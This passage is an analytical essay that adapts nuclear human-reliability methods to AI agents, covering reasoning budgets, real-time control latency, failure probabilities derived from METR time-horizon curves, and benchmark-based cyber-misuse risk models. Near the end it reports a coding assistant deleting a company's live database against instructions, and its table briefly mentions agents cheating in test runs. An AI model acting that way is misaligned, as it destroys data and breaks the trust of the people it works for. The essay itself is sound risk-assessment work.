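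*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) points out that an average gain can also hide tasks that a model solved at low effort and failed at high effort. Such reversals can happen by chance, so they don't prove that the extra reasoning did harm. If a model solves a task 80% of the time at low effort and 90% at high effort, and is run once at each setting, there is still an 8% chance that it will succeed at low effort and fail at high effort.

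None of these benchmarks uses the fruit or grade questions, so the newest models might still get worse on those.

### A multiplier that would have to rise again

SPAR-H's time multiplier can only fall as available time increases. Ghosal and colleagues' results for the smallest model would need one that falls and then rises:

| Average reasoning tokens | Failure rate | Multiplier relative to 385 tokens |
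|---|---|---|
| 385 | 17.8% | 1 |
| 1,100 | 12.7% | 0.71 |
| 15,980 | 29.7% | 1.67 |

An analyst with only the first two rows would calculate a multiplier of 0.80 per doubling. Extrapolating to 15,980 tokens with that multiplier gives a failure rate of 5.4%, less than a fifth of the actual rate.

These figures come from making a model use more tokens, whereas the time available to a crew is only a limit. Raising a token limit that the model doesn't know about can't affect runs that would have finished within the old limit. It can lower accuracy only when the software would have forced a correct answer at the old limit and the model instead goes on to reason its way to a wrong one. Effort settings and stated budgets, by contrast, change how the model works from the start. An analyst should therefore use separate multipliers for raising a hidden limit and for asking for more reasoning.

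One could add a separate factor for distracting input, as HRA does for conditions other than time. An operator can often tell in advance that a prompt will include irrelevant documents. But a fixed multiplier would be wrong for the counting questions, where distractors did almost no harm until the model reasoned at length. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), longer answers were more accurate on some benchmarks without distractors, but less accurate on every benchmark when distractors were present. The models set these lengths themselves, so part of the pattern may be due to confusion causing both longer answers and more errors. Still, the factor would probably have to depend on the amount of reasoning.

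Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy without making the reasoning longer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that adding a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and that longer additions halved it. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems. An analyst who saw only the token counts might mistake the shorter reasoning for efficiency.

A second repair is to give each type of task its own best budget and raise the multiplier for budgets above or below it. This fits the curves most closely. Zhou and colleagues put the best budget at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest of 500 maths problems and 7,500 for the hardest. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that, on questions a model sometimes gets right, accuracy peaked near the average length of its correct answers or slightly below. Length made little difference on questions the model nearly always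 or almost never got right. The average length of correct answers would be a convenient starting point for the best budget, but it comes from answers produced without a set budget, so the analyst would have to check it by setting budgets.

The IDHEAS-ECA formula can represent such a curve, because a larger budget can raise a model's Pc while it lowers Pt. If Pt falls from 30% to 10% and Pc rises from 10% to 30%, the total failure rate is 37% before and after. If Pc rises further, the larger budget increases the total failure rate.

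The third and simplest repair is to stop giving credit for extra reasoning beyond the largest budget tested. In the example above, this would keep the estimate at 12.7% instead of dropping to 5.4%. That is still less than half the real failure rate of 29.7%, because the cap doesn't add a penalty when extra reasoning lowers accuracy. The cap works better if the operator also keeps the reasoning budget within the tested range. Operators can usually do this because they set the model's budget, whereas a nuclear crew can't choose its deadline.

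For most uses, capping both credit and budget is the sensible default because it requires the least data. The analyst could add a distraction factor where prompts often contain irrelevant material, and estimate the best budget for tasks the agent will repeat many times.

### Whether human methods know the effect

Nuclear methods do not treat a later deadline as a cause of worse performance. The SPAR-H guidance mentions fatigue and lapses of attention, but these depend on how long someone has been working, not on the deadline.

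A crew could presumably also reach the right diagnosis, keep discussing it and change its mind. A time-reliability curve can't show this, because a crew that has responded correctly once is still counted as a success. To find out whether crews overthink, researchers would have to record each diagnosis a crew considers during a simulator session and check whether the crew abandons correct ones.

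## Deadlines in real-time control by AI models

People usually set a reasoning budget to control cost. When a model steers a car, moves a robot arm or plays a fast game, however, the time limit comes from the situation, which keeps changing while the model works. Time available then means the same as it does for a reactor crew, but it is milliseconds or seconds instead of minutes.

### Where the delay comes from

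The delay between an event and the response is the time it takes the sensors to capture the event, the data to reach the computer running the model, the model to compute a decision, and the motors to carry it out. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured most of these delays for robots at the company Physical Intelligence. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, controlled the robots from another computer in the same building.

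| Source of delay | Mobile robot | Fixed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model's computation | 97 ms | 97 ms |
| Network | 21 ms | 7 ms |
| Resizing images | 11 ms | 1 ms |
| Other | 10 ms | 3 ms |
| Total | 139 ms | 109 ms |

Even with an instantaneous model, the mobile robot would have a delay of 42 ms. The table also omits the time taken by the movement itself, which can be much longer. In *DrivingBench* (2026), where language models drive a real Toyota Corolla, the wheel took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90% of a steering change when the car was rolling, and 4.0 seconds from rest.

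Because of the delay, a decision that was right for the model's input image can be wrong by the time it takes effect. Suppose a box moves along a conveyor at half a metre per second, and the model calculates exactly where to close the gripper. After 139 ms the box has moved 7 cm, so the gripper misses it. *DynamicVLA* (2026) points out that tests with stationary objects largely hide this kind of failure.

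The models driving the Corolla were far slower than the robots. The median time between a driving command and the tool call before it was 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.5 for Grok and 22.2 for Fable. When the car accepted a command from Astra, it had typically driven about 4 metres since the last image Astra had received.

### The chance of a late decision

The nuclear comparison of distributions applies here directly. Suppose a controller's total delay is lognormal with a median of 120 ms and a spread σ of 0.3, and each decision is due within 200 ms. The share of late decisions is

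1 − Φ(ln(200/120)/0.3) = 1 − Φ(1.70) ≈ 4.4%

This is the NRC's time term, Pt, in milliseconds instead of minutes. The deadline can vary too, since a pedestrian may step out close to the car or far ahead of it. If the deadline is lognormal with a median of 200 ms and a σ of 0.2, and is independent of the delay, the combined spread is √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36 and the share of late responses rises to 7.8%.

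Real driving performance can fall more abruptly than this curve. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an experiment that added artificial delays to driving models. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the models completed 92% to 100% of their routes. With 200 ms, they completed at most 8% and collided on 83% to 100%. The percentages are close to multiples of one-twelfth, so each may come from only a dozen or so routes, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance. The drop was probably so abrupt because the added delay was the same for every decision, so once it exceeded what the car could tolerate, every decision was late.

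### Trading wrong decisions for late ones

More reasoning usually makes a decision better and later. To see the combined effect, keep the 200 ms deadline and the σ of 0.3, and suppose that 20% of decisions are wrong at a median delay of 80 ms and that every extra 20 ms of reasoning halves this share:

| Median delay | Wrong | Late | Wrong or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 20% | 0.1% | 20.1% |
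| 100 ms | 10% | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| 120 ms | 5% | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| 140 ms | 2.5% | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| 160 ms | 1.25% | 22.8% | 23.8% |

The last column combines the other two as IDHEAS-ECA does, and is lowest near 115 ms. Up to that point, an extra millisecond prevents more wrong decisions than it causes late ones. With a deadline of 150 ms, the best of these five medians would be 100 ms, and 18% of decisions would still fail. The best amount of reasoning for a model therefore depends on the deadline.

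*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) measured both kinds of failure in Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road between moving cars. The cars moved every 400, 200, 100 or 50 tokens, whether or not the model had chosen a move. The researchers trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways and tested it on a task it had not practised, crossing the road and coming back. They counted a failure as late if a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning, and as wrong if the model moved the frog into danger.

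| Training | Tokens per update | Late | Wrong | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the model | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced move at the deadline | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| The game moves on during reasoning | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

With the first method, a model that had always had unlimited time never made a wrong move, but it also never won under the tightest deadline. The second method forced a move, as in budget forcing, which removed every late failure but replaced most of them with wrong moves. The third method did best under time pressure because it let the model choose when to stop reasoning. Its training started with slow traffic and gradually sped it up. The model received each new position while it was still reasoning, so it could revise a move that had become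 dangerous.

Failures caused by late decisions can't always be separated from those caused by wrong ones. For example, a car may hit a waiting frog because an earlier move left the frog in the middle of the road. The study also covers only one small model in two simple games, and it measures time in tokens.

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the best trade-off between speed and accuracy by compressing models instead of shortening their reasoning. They stored some layers' numbers in 4 bits instead of 8, which makes a model faster but less accurate. One test was a simulated stock exchange that used a day of real Nvidia and Amazon prices and gave quicker agents better prices. The other was the fighting game Street Fighter, where the compressed model fought a 16-bit version of itself.

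| Share of layers in 4 bits | Trading delay | Daily return | Game delay | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | Not reported | Not reported | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |

Both columns of results rise and then fall. The evidence for the rise is weak. The improvement from 72.5% to 80% is a difference of three matches out of the 40 played per pair, and the trading results come from a single day. The fall is much clearer. In Street Fighter, it happens because each of a character's actions takes about 200 ms to play out, so a model faster than that loses accuracy without gaining anything from its speed.

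The trading test has no deadline. A slow order still goes through, but at a worse price. An analyst therefore can't describe such a task with a probability of being late, and has to estimate how much value a decision loses with each millisecond of delay.

In *StreamDecisionBench*, Lin and Wang (2026) study a similar case, in which software keeps applying a model's last answer until a new one arrives. For example, a call recorder has to pause while a customer reads out card details. They score the share of time during which the decision in force is correct. If the right decision changes every 10 seconds and a model that always answers correctly takes 2.35 seconds to respond, it scores about 76%, because the old decision stays in force for 2.35 seconds after every change.

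That was Astra's median delay in the tests. Astra was right 99.9% of the time when delay was ignored, but its decision in force was right only 49.5% of the time, averaged over update intervals from half a second to 8 seconds. Jev, a commercial model that answers in 0.23 seconds, was right 62.4% of the time when delay was ignored and 58.5% in force. When updates came every 8 seconds, Astra scored 87.5% in force, the highest of the main group of models. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would not have helped anyone choose one for the faster streams.

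### Ways of meeting the deadline

The most direct approach is to reduce the time required by using a smaller model or less reasoning. In *TacitVLA* (2026), a driving model took 127 ms to produce an action without written reasoning and 269 ms with it. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports a small language-based planner that takes 43 ms without reasoning and still makes about ten decisions a second when it writes ten tokens of reasoning per decision. Ten tokens is very little compared with the thousands that models use on maths problems. *BLUE* (2026) adds a tiny network that decides at each moment of driving whether the model should reason in words, since unnecessary reasoning can make the driving worse.

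A smaller model helps only if its decisions are good enough. In the trading test, a 7-billion-parameter model answered in half the time the 14-billion-parameter model took, but it lost money at every setting reported in the main results.

Planning ahead lengthens the time available. The robots tested by Black and colleagues execute one action every 20 ms, far faster than the model can run, so the model produces 50 actions at a time, enough for one second. Usually, the robot carries out 25 of them, stops, and waits for the next 50. Starting the next plan early avoids the pause, but the new plan may conflict with the old one. If the old plan takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it under, switching midway produces a violent jerk, and averaging the two could send the arm into the obstacle.

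Their solution, real-time chunking, works as follows:

1. While the robot is carrying out the current plan, the model starts computing the next one from the latest camera image.
2. The software predicts how many actions the robot will complete in the meantime, using the longest of the last ten delays.
3. It fixes those actions in the new plan, because the robot will have carried them out before the plan is ready.
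4. The model fills in the rest so that it continues smoothly from the fixed part. The old plan's influence fades for actions further ahead.
5. The robot switches to the new plan as soon as it is ready.

With 25 actions in reserve, the model has about half a second to produce its next actions instead of 20 ms. The researchers tested the method in 480 runs on six tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match and folding a shirt, with 0, 100 or 200 ms of added delay. The added delay had no measurable effect on how fast robots using real-time chunking worked, but it steadily slowed robots that stopped and waited. With 100 or 200 ms of added delay, averaging successive plans made the robot shake so badly that its safety stop triggered. Real-time chunking did better even though it takes longer to compute than the ordinary method, 97 ms against 76 ms.

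The reserve limits how quickly a robot can react because, as *πR²* (2026) points out, the robot can't respond to something that happens after it has committed to an action. With 200 ms of added delay, the fixed part covers 16 actions, or about a third of a second. That hardly matters when the robot is handling a shirt lying on a table, but it would matter if someone put a hand in the way. *VLALagBench* (2026) tests robot models on moving objects at controlled delays, and relates their success to how old the robot's information is and how long the robot stands idle. A simple model based on these two quantities predicts success at untested delays, which is close to what an analyst wants from a time factor.

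Designers can also run a fast model and a slow one together. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that advance after a fixed number of tokens: crossing a road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. In their combined agent, one model reasons continuously about a long-term plan. Near the end of each step, a second model reads the latest position and the unfinished reasoning, then picks a move before the step ends.

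When the researchers cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the slow planner's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while the combined agent's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The fast model alone met the deadlines, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. The combined agent also scored highest when they measured real time instead of tokens, although each step then lasted six minutes, which is not a very demanding deadline. It had the advantage of more computation, though, because it runs two models. The design did much worse when Schneider and colleagues built it on a small model trained without time pressure, earning only 18% of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks.

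A slow model's corrections can do harm if they arrive after the situation has changed. Lin and Wang replayed recorded answers from Jev together with slower ones from GPT-5.6 Terra, with updates every second. Jev alone scored 56.7%. When Terra's late answers could overwrite newer ones from Jev, the score fell to 49.4%. Preventing older answers from replacing newer ones restored the score to 56.7%, so the corrections gave no benefit at that speed. With a better fast model and Astra as the corrector, the average over all speeds rose from 63.4% to 69.5%, the best result in the study.

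Driving systems divide the work in the same way, reasoning in language a few times a second and steering many times a second. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) tests this arrangement with computation delays included. It notes that earlier language-based driving agents slow the simulator down or repeat old commands while the model computes. An analyst who takes a success rate from a slowed simulator would be assuming Pt is zero.

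A real-time controller needs a default action for when no decision arrives in time. In the games by Wen and colleagues, the car-dodger and the snake keep going in the same direction and the cook stands still. Neither default is safe everywhere, since a snake that keeps going hits a wall and a car that stops may be on a railway crossing. Stopping can also make steering slower. In *DrivingBench*, Fable drove stop-and-go, so it often had to steer from rest, when the wheel takes twice as long to turn. Another precaution is to discard late output. *DynamicVLA* skips the first actions of a new plan if their time has already passed and starts from the first one that is still current.

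### What a control room does not have

A crew may face a particular emergency once in a career, while a controller that decides five times a second makes 18,000 decisions an hour. If 4.4% of those decisions are late, the controller misses about 800 deadlines an hour. That rate would be unacceptable for a reactor crew, but most of the controller's misses do no damage because the car holds its previous steering angle for another fifth of a second and the next decision corrects it.

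A crew's deadline comes from the plant, whereas the 200 ms limit is a setting in the controller's software. The physical deadline may be several seconds away on an empty road, or may already have passed when a child runs in front of the vehicle. The share of decisions that exceed the limit is therefore not a failure probability until someone has worked out which late decisions matter.

Often a failure takes several late decisions in a row. If 4.4% of decisions are late, independently of one another, five consecutive late decisions, or one second without a new command, would occur about once in two weeks of continuous operation. But delays are not independent when many robots share a server or a network, because a queue that delays one decision also delays the next. The same 4.4% could come from a single 160-second overload every hour that makes every decision late. An operator who records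 only the average share of late decisions couldn't tell these two systems apart.

Delays can also be correlated with danger. A model that chooses how long to reason will probably take longest in confusing scenes, where a quick response matters most. Suppose 2% of scenes are hazardous, and the model is late in half of those and on time everywhere else. It is late in only 1% of all scenes, less than a quarter of the figure in the earlier example, but it is late in half of the scenes where someone could get hurt. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, makes the related point that most moments need no deep reasoning and a few need a lot.

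A controller produces 18,000 measured delays in an hour, so the operator can count the late ones, find the longest runs of them and identify the scenes in which they occur. An analyst who has to extrapolate a crew's time-reliability curve has much less data to work with.

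## From time-horizon curves to failure probabilities per demand

An agent that works only a few times a week produces data on its failure rate much more slowly than a controller that makes thousands of decisions an hour. An analyst who wants an estimate before deployment therefore has to derive it from tests on other tasks. METR's curves are an obvious starting point, but they give a success rate for each task length, while a plant risk model needs a failure probability per demand, which is the probability that a component fails on one occasion when it has to act.

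An analyst can get from one to the other in seven steps:

1. Define the demand, including what triggers it, what counts as success and by when.
2. Estimate how long a skilled person would take, as a spread of task lengths.
3. Choose a curve of success against task length for the agent.
4. Average the failure probability over the task lengths.
5. Add the runs that will end because the budget or the time runs out.
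6. Take off the failures that someone else will catch and correct in time.
7. State the uncertainty.

Steps 4 to 6 amount to

P = [1 − (1 − F)(1 − Pt)] × m

where F is the average failure probability from the curve, Pt is the chance of running out of budget or time, and m is the chance that nobody catches a failure.

### A worked case

Suppose a company wants an agent to restore its website whenever an automatic check finds it down. The agent succeeds if the site is back within 30 minutes and no data is lost. Judging by past incidents, half of these jobs would take a skilled person 2 minutes, 40% would take 10 minutes, and 10% would take an hour.

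METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 provides an example curve. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) reported a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. This example is an illustration, not an estimate for any current agent, because METR later revised the 50% horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes and newer models have longer horizons.

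An exponential curve has one adjustable parameter, so it can pass through only one of the two points, and here it is fitted to the 50% point. The Weibull curve passes through both points when k = 0.48, and the log-logistic curve does when β = 0.58.

| Task length | Failure, exponential | Failure, Weibull | Failure, log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.2% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 minutes | 0.5% | 6.2% | 5.2% |
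| 10 minutes | 2.4% | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| 1 hour | 13% | 28% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 68% | 59% | 57% |
| 40 hours | 99.7% | 85% | 78% |

On a 10-minute task, the constant-rate assumption gives the agent one-fifth the failure probability that the other curves give. It also puts the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, more than three times what METR measured, so the analyst should not use it here.

With the Weibull curve, the average failure probability over the company's jobs is 0.5 × 6.2% + 0.4 × 13.0% + 0.1 × 27.9% = 11.1%. The log-logistic gives 10.3%. Reading the Weibull curve at the mean length of 11 minutes gives 13.5%. On all three curves, each extra minute adds less to the failure probability than the one before, so using the mean length always overstates the average.

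METR sets generous token and time limits, so its curve includes few runs that were cut off before they finished. If 2% of runs would miss the company's 30-minute limit, the failure probability rises from 11.1% to 12.9%. Changing the agent's reasoning budget could also change F, and the analyst would need a multiplier measured on similar tasks to account for this.

Finally, suppose an engineer on duty catches and repairs 80% of the agent's failures in time. The probability of an unrepaired failure is then 12.9% × 0.2 = 2.6%, if the engineer's misses are independent of the agent's failures. Under THERP's formula for moderate dependence, the engineer's miss rate would rise from 20% to 31%, and the probability of an unrepaired failure would rise to 4.0%. Measuring the agent and the engineer together would avoid having to guess the level of dependence. Radpour cites a medical study of this kind,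 in which adding AI advice cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

### How uncertain the result is

The two horizons and the company's task lengths are all estimates. METR mostly times people who are new to the job, who can take many times as long as people who do it regularly. If the company timed its own engineers, its task lengths may be several times too short for METR's scale.

| Change to the Weibull estimate | Failure probability per demand |
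|---|---|
| No change | 2.6% |
| 80% horizon of 54 minutes instead of 27 | 1.6% |
| 50% horizon of 20 hours instead of 289 minutes | 3.0% |
| Task lengths five times as long | 4.7% |
| Moderate dependence between engineer and agent | 4.0% |
| Longer tasks and moderate dependence together | 7.4% |

A reasonable statement would be "about 3%, plausibly between 1.5% and 7.5%", with a warning that the company's jobs may differ from METR's tasks in other ways besides length.

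In the 20-hour row, the longer 50% horizon makes the estimate worse. With the 80% horizon fixed, it flattens the curve, and a flatter curve has more failures on short tasks. METR's upper limit for the 50% horizon was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data, according to The Decoder. In January, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The added tasks help to estimate the long end of the curve, but the company mostly needs the short end.

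The analyst can reduce the uncertainty by running trials. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for combining a prior estimate with limited data. For example, the analyst could treat the curve's 11% as if it came from 20 runs with 2.2 failures. If the agent then failed 6 of 200 trial runs on the company's own incidents, the updated estimate would be 8.2/220, or 3.7%, with the trials weighted ten times as heavily as the curve. At failure rates of several percent, a few hundred realistic runs provide better evidence than any conversion from the curve, so the curve is mainly useful before those runs are available.

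### Failures per demand and failures per hour

If the website goes down three times a week, a failure probability of 2.6% per demand means about four failures a year. The number of failures depends as much on the demand rate as on the agent, so a company with ten times as many outages would have ten times as many failures.

The exponential curve above gives a hazard rate of about 14% per hour of human work within one task. An agent that does an hour's work in ten minutes incurs the full hour's risk in those ten minutes, and it incurs none of this risk while waiting for an alarm. An analyst therefore can't get the yearly figure by multiplying the hazard rate by the hours the agent runs.

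But an agent can also fail while it waits for a demand. If the software crashes once every 1,000 hours and nobody notices for 10 hours, the agent is unavailable about 1% of the time. That adds roughly one percentage point to the failure probability per demand, before allowing for the chance that someone catches the failure. Nuclear analysts likewise separate a pump's failure to start, which they count per demand, from its failure to keep running, which they count per hour.

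Safety targets are also stated either per demand or per unit of time. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To compare an agent's failure probability per demand with this target, an analyst would need to know how many demands arise per flight hour and what share of failures would be catastrophic.

### Reliability at 99% and beyond

A 2.6% failure rate may be tolerable for a website, but many safety functions need 1% or 0.1%. The same three curves give these horizons:

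| Curve | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.2 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Log-logistic | 6.7 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Weibull | 2.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

A fiftieth of a second is too short for a person to do a useful task, so the last column means that the curves can't support a claim of 99.9% reliability for this agent on any task.

The Weibull and log-logistic 99% horizons differ by a factor of 2.7, whereas Ord reports a factor of 20. The factor is probably smaller here because the two curves have to agree at both 50% and 80%, which makes the ratio between their 99% horizons equal to (50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)^0.42. The 50% horizon here is 11 times the 80% horizon, and it would have to be more than 1,200 times as long for the ratio to reach 20.

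The curves Ord compares could differ at 80% because each was fitted to the full set of results. If a Weibull with k = 0.6 and a log-logistic with β = 1.13 share a 50% horizon, their 80% horizons differ by a factor of about 1.9, which noisy data might not rule out, and their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Ord doesn't give the fitted values behind his figure, so this example shows only how such a gap can arise.

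The gap between the two curves in the worked case also grows as the required reliability rises, from 6.5-fold at 99.9% to about 16-fold at 99.99%. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" and says that much useful work needs reliability at that level. The worked case has a smaller gap but still supports his caution, because both answers are in seconds and depend on extending a curve far below the 80% point.

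### How many runs would settle one in a thousand

The curves can't settle such a low failure rate, so testers have to measure it directly. An agent that fails with probability p completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this falls to 5% at 2,995 runs, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, testers need about 4,700 runs in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

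An agent whose true failure rate is below the limit can easily fail this test. With a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it would complete 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. Even at 1 in 10,000, it would do so only 74% of the time. Measuring a rate of about 1 in 1,000 to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would take roughly 96,000 runs.

These numbers are valid only if the runs are independent and the tasks are drawn from the real mix. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks 30 times each and sees no failures. If an agent either always solves a task or never does, the other 29 runs of each task add no information. The tester has then tested only 100 cases and can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs all ended the same way for 83% of model-task pairs, which suggests that agents come close to this pattern. A tester should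 therefore use most of the runs on new tasks.

Detecting inconsistency still requires repeated runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found that outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run, and larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones. But five runs can only detect large inconsistencies, since an agent that fails a task 1% of the time will pass all five runs 95% of the time.

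Scoring has to be as reliable as the agent. In the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the other 26. Even if only 1% of a test's reference answers were wrong, a perfect agent would appear to fail 1% of the time, ten times the rate the tester wants to rule out.

### Which way to err

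Nuclear analysts who want to be cautious raise the human error probability, but raising an AI agent's failure probability isn't always cautious, because sometimes the danger is that the agent succeeds.

The dangerous mistake is to underestimate failure on short, routine tasks if the agent performs a safety function, such as closing a valve or restoring a service, and to underestimate success on long tasks if an attacker is using the agent. In the worked case, the exponential curve underestimates both. It gives the lowest failure rate at 10 minutes, and its success rate at 40 hours is 0.3%, compared with 15% for the Weibull and 22% for the log-logistic.

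| Choice | Agent performs a safety function | Attacker uses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Curve in the worked case | Weibull | Log-logistic |
| Several attempts or occasions | Chance that all succeed | Chance that at least one succeeds |
| Runs in which the agent cheated | Failures | Successes, if the trick would work in a real attack |
| Budget | What the operator will really allow | The most an attacker could afford |

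The number of attempts, and whether all of them or only one must succeed, can affect the failure probability more than the choice of curve. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding three times in a row, but a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. An attacker with a 22% chance of completing a 40-hour task would have a 92% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. That chance would be lower if the attempts tended to fail for the same reason.

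Reading the curve at the mean task length also overstates average failure and so understates average success. This error is cautious for the company with the website but not for a misuse model.

Old measurements are also a problem in misuse models, because attackers can switch to newer agents. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time for the length of security tasks that agents can complete at 4.7 months in February 2026, down from an estimate of 8 months the previous November. At 4.7 months per doubling, a horizon measured ten months ago would now be more than four times as long. In the worked case, this would raise the log-logistic success rate on a 40-hour task from 22% to 41%.

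AISI later reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded the faster trend. Since both models almost always solved the longest tasks in AISI's set, a cautious misuse model can't use the longest tested task as a limit.

### Risk models that start from benchmark results

The most developed attempts to put benchmark results into a risk model come from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and concern misuse. SaferAI uses benchmark results to indicate how capable an agent is, and asks experts what that capability would mean for an attack.

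*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of one step in an attack on a large company, creating and installing malware. The researchers ranked the 40 hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark by how long the fastest human team had needed for each. Experts saw five of these tasks, with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each one, they estimated the attackers' chance of success if that was the hardest task the attackers' language model could solve. The chance was 25% without a model, 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve everything in Cybench.

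Cybench takes the fastest successful attempt at each task, while METR averages over successful attempts. An analyst who put a Cybench time into METR's curve would therefore underestimate the task's length and overestimate the agent's chance of success.

The experts also asked whether "solve" meant once or consistently, and in one attempt or several. The researchers noticed that experts were assuming different answers. This can change an estimate greatly, since an agent with a 20% success rate on a task has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

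The larger study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. The probability of success is itself a product over the steps of the attack:

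P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here sᵢ is success at step i and B is the benchmark result. The product is sensitive to small errors in the step probabilities. Ten steps at 80% each give an 11% chance of success, and ten at 85% give 20%, so an error of five percentage points in every step nearly doubles the estimate.

B stands for the hardest task an agent can complete in a single-sample test. The researchers converted a 55% score on Cybench, achieved by the best AI of the time, into one such task. But an agent that always solves the 22 easiest of the 40 tasks and never solves the others would score 55%, and an agent with a 55% chance of solving each task would also score 55% on average. The first agent would be much more dependable on an easy step, while the second could sometimes complete a step that the first never could. Murray and colleagues count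 the benchmarks as saturated when AI can reliably perform all their tasks, but a single-sample test can't establish that reliability.

Nine security experts made the estimates for one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human estimates was sometimes more than ten times the increase based on the model's.

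Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven scenarios and lowered it in two. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to the language model's narrower ranges, which cut off the baseline's high values and lowered the average. They sensibly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but the risk models can still help identify which steps of an attack are worth measuring better.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) instead asked respondents about the final outcome. When they assumed that the AI capability was widely available, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage that year roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold. Asking about the outcome avoids errors from multiplying estimates for many steps, but makes it harder to find the step on which experts disagree. The sample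 was small, and the report describes all its estimates as highly uncertain.

### What a converted probability can hide

Real tasks differ from benchmark tasks, and experts disagree about how much this matters. In the pilot by Murray and colleagues, one group thought that a model able to solve hard hacking challenges would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that the challenges were isolated puzzles and gave little evidence about the messy work of making malware. For a model that could solve a four-hour challenge, the first group's final estimates of the attackers' chance of success were 55% to 60%, while the second group's were 33%. More runs on the same benchmark would not have settled this disagreement, but a trial with real users or on real incidents might.

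A single failure probability also doesn't show whether failures will cluster. A probability of 2.6% could mean that the agent and the engineer have a 2.6% chance of both failing to fix any given outage, or that they always fail on one kind of outage, which makes up 2.6% of the total. The average number of failures per year is the same, but in the second case a faulty update that causes ten such outages in a week will cause ten failures, and a second copy of the agent would not help. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* suggests copulas, functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together, but using them still requires an estimate of how strong the dependence is. Sorting past failures by cause is a more practical start.

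The probability also doesn't reflect how severe a failure is. In the example, the agent fails whether it leaves the website down after 30 minutes or deletes the customer database. Rabanser and colleagues mention a real case in which a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. Their safety score multiplies the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores the same as one that commits high-severity violations in 1%. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an average can hide rare disasters.

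For the website, the analyst should treat the two failures as separate events in the risk model, each with its own probability and consequences. METR's curve can help estimate the probability that a run leaves the task unfinished, but not the probability that it destroys data, because METR records both outcomes simply as failures.
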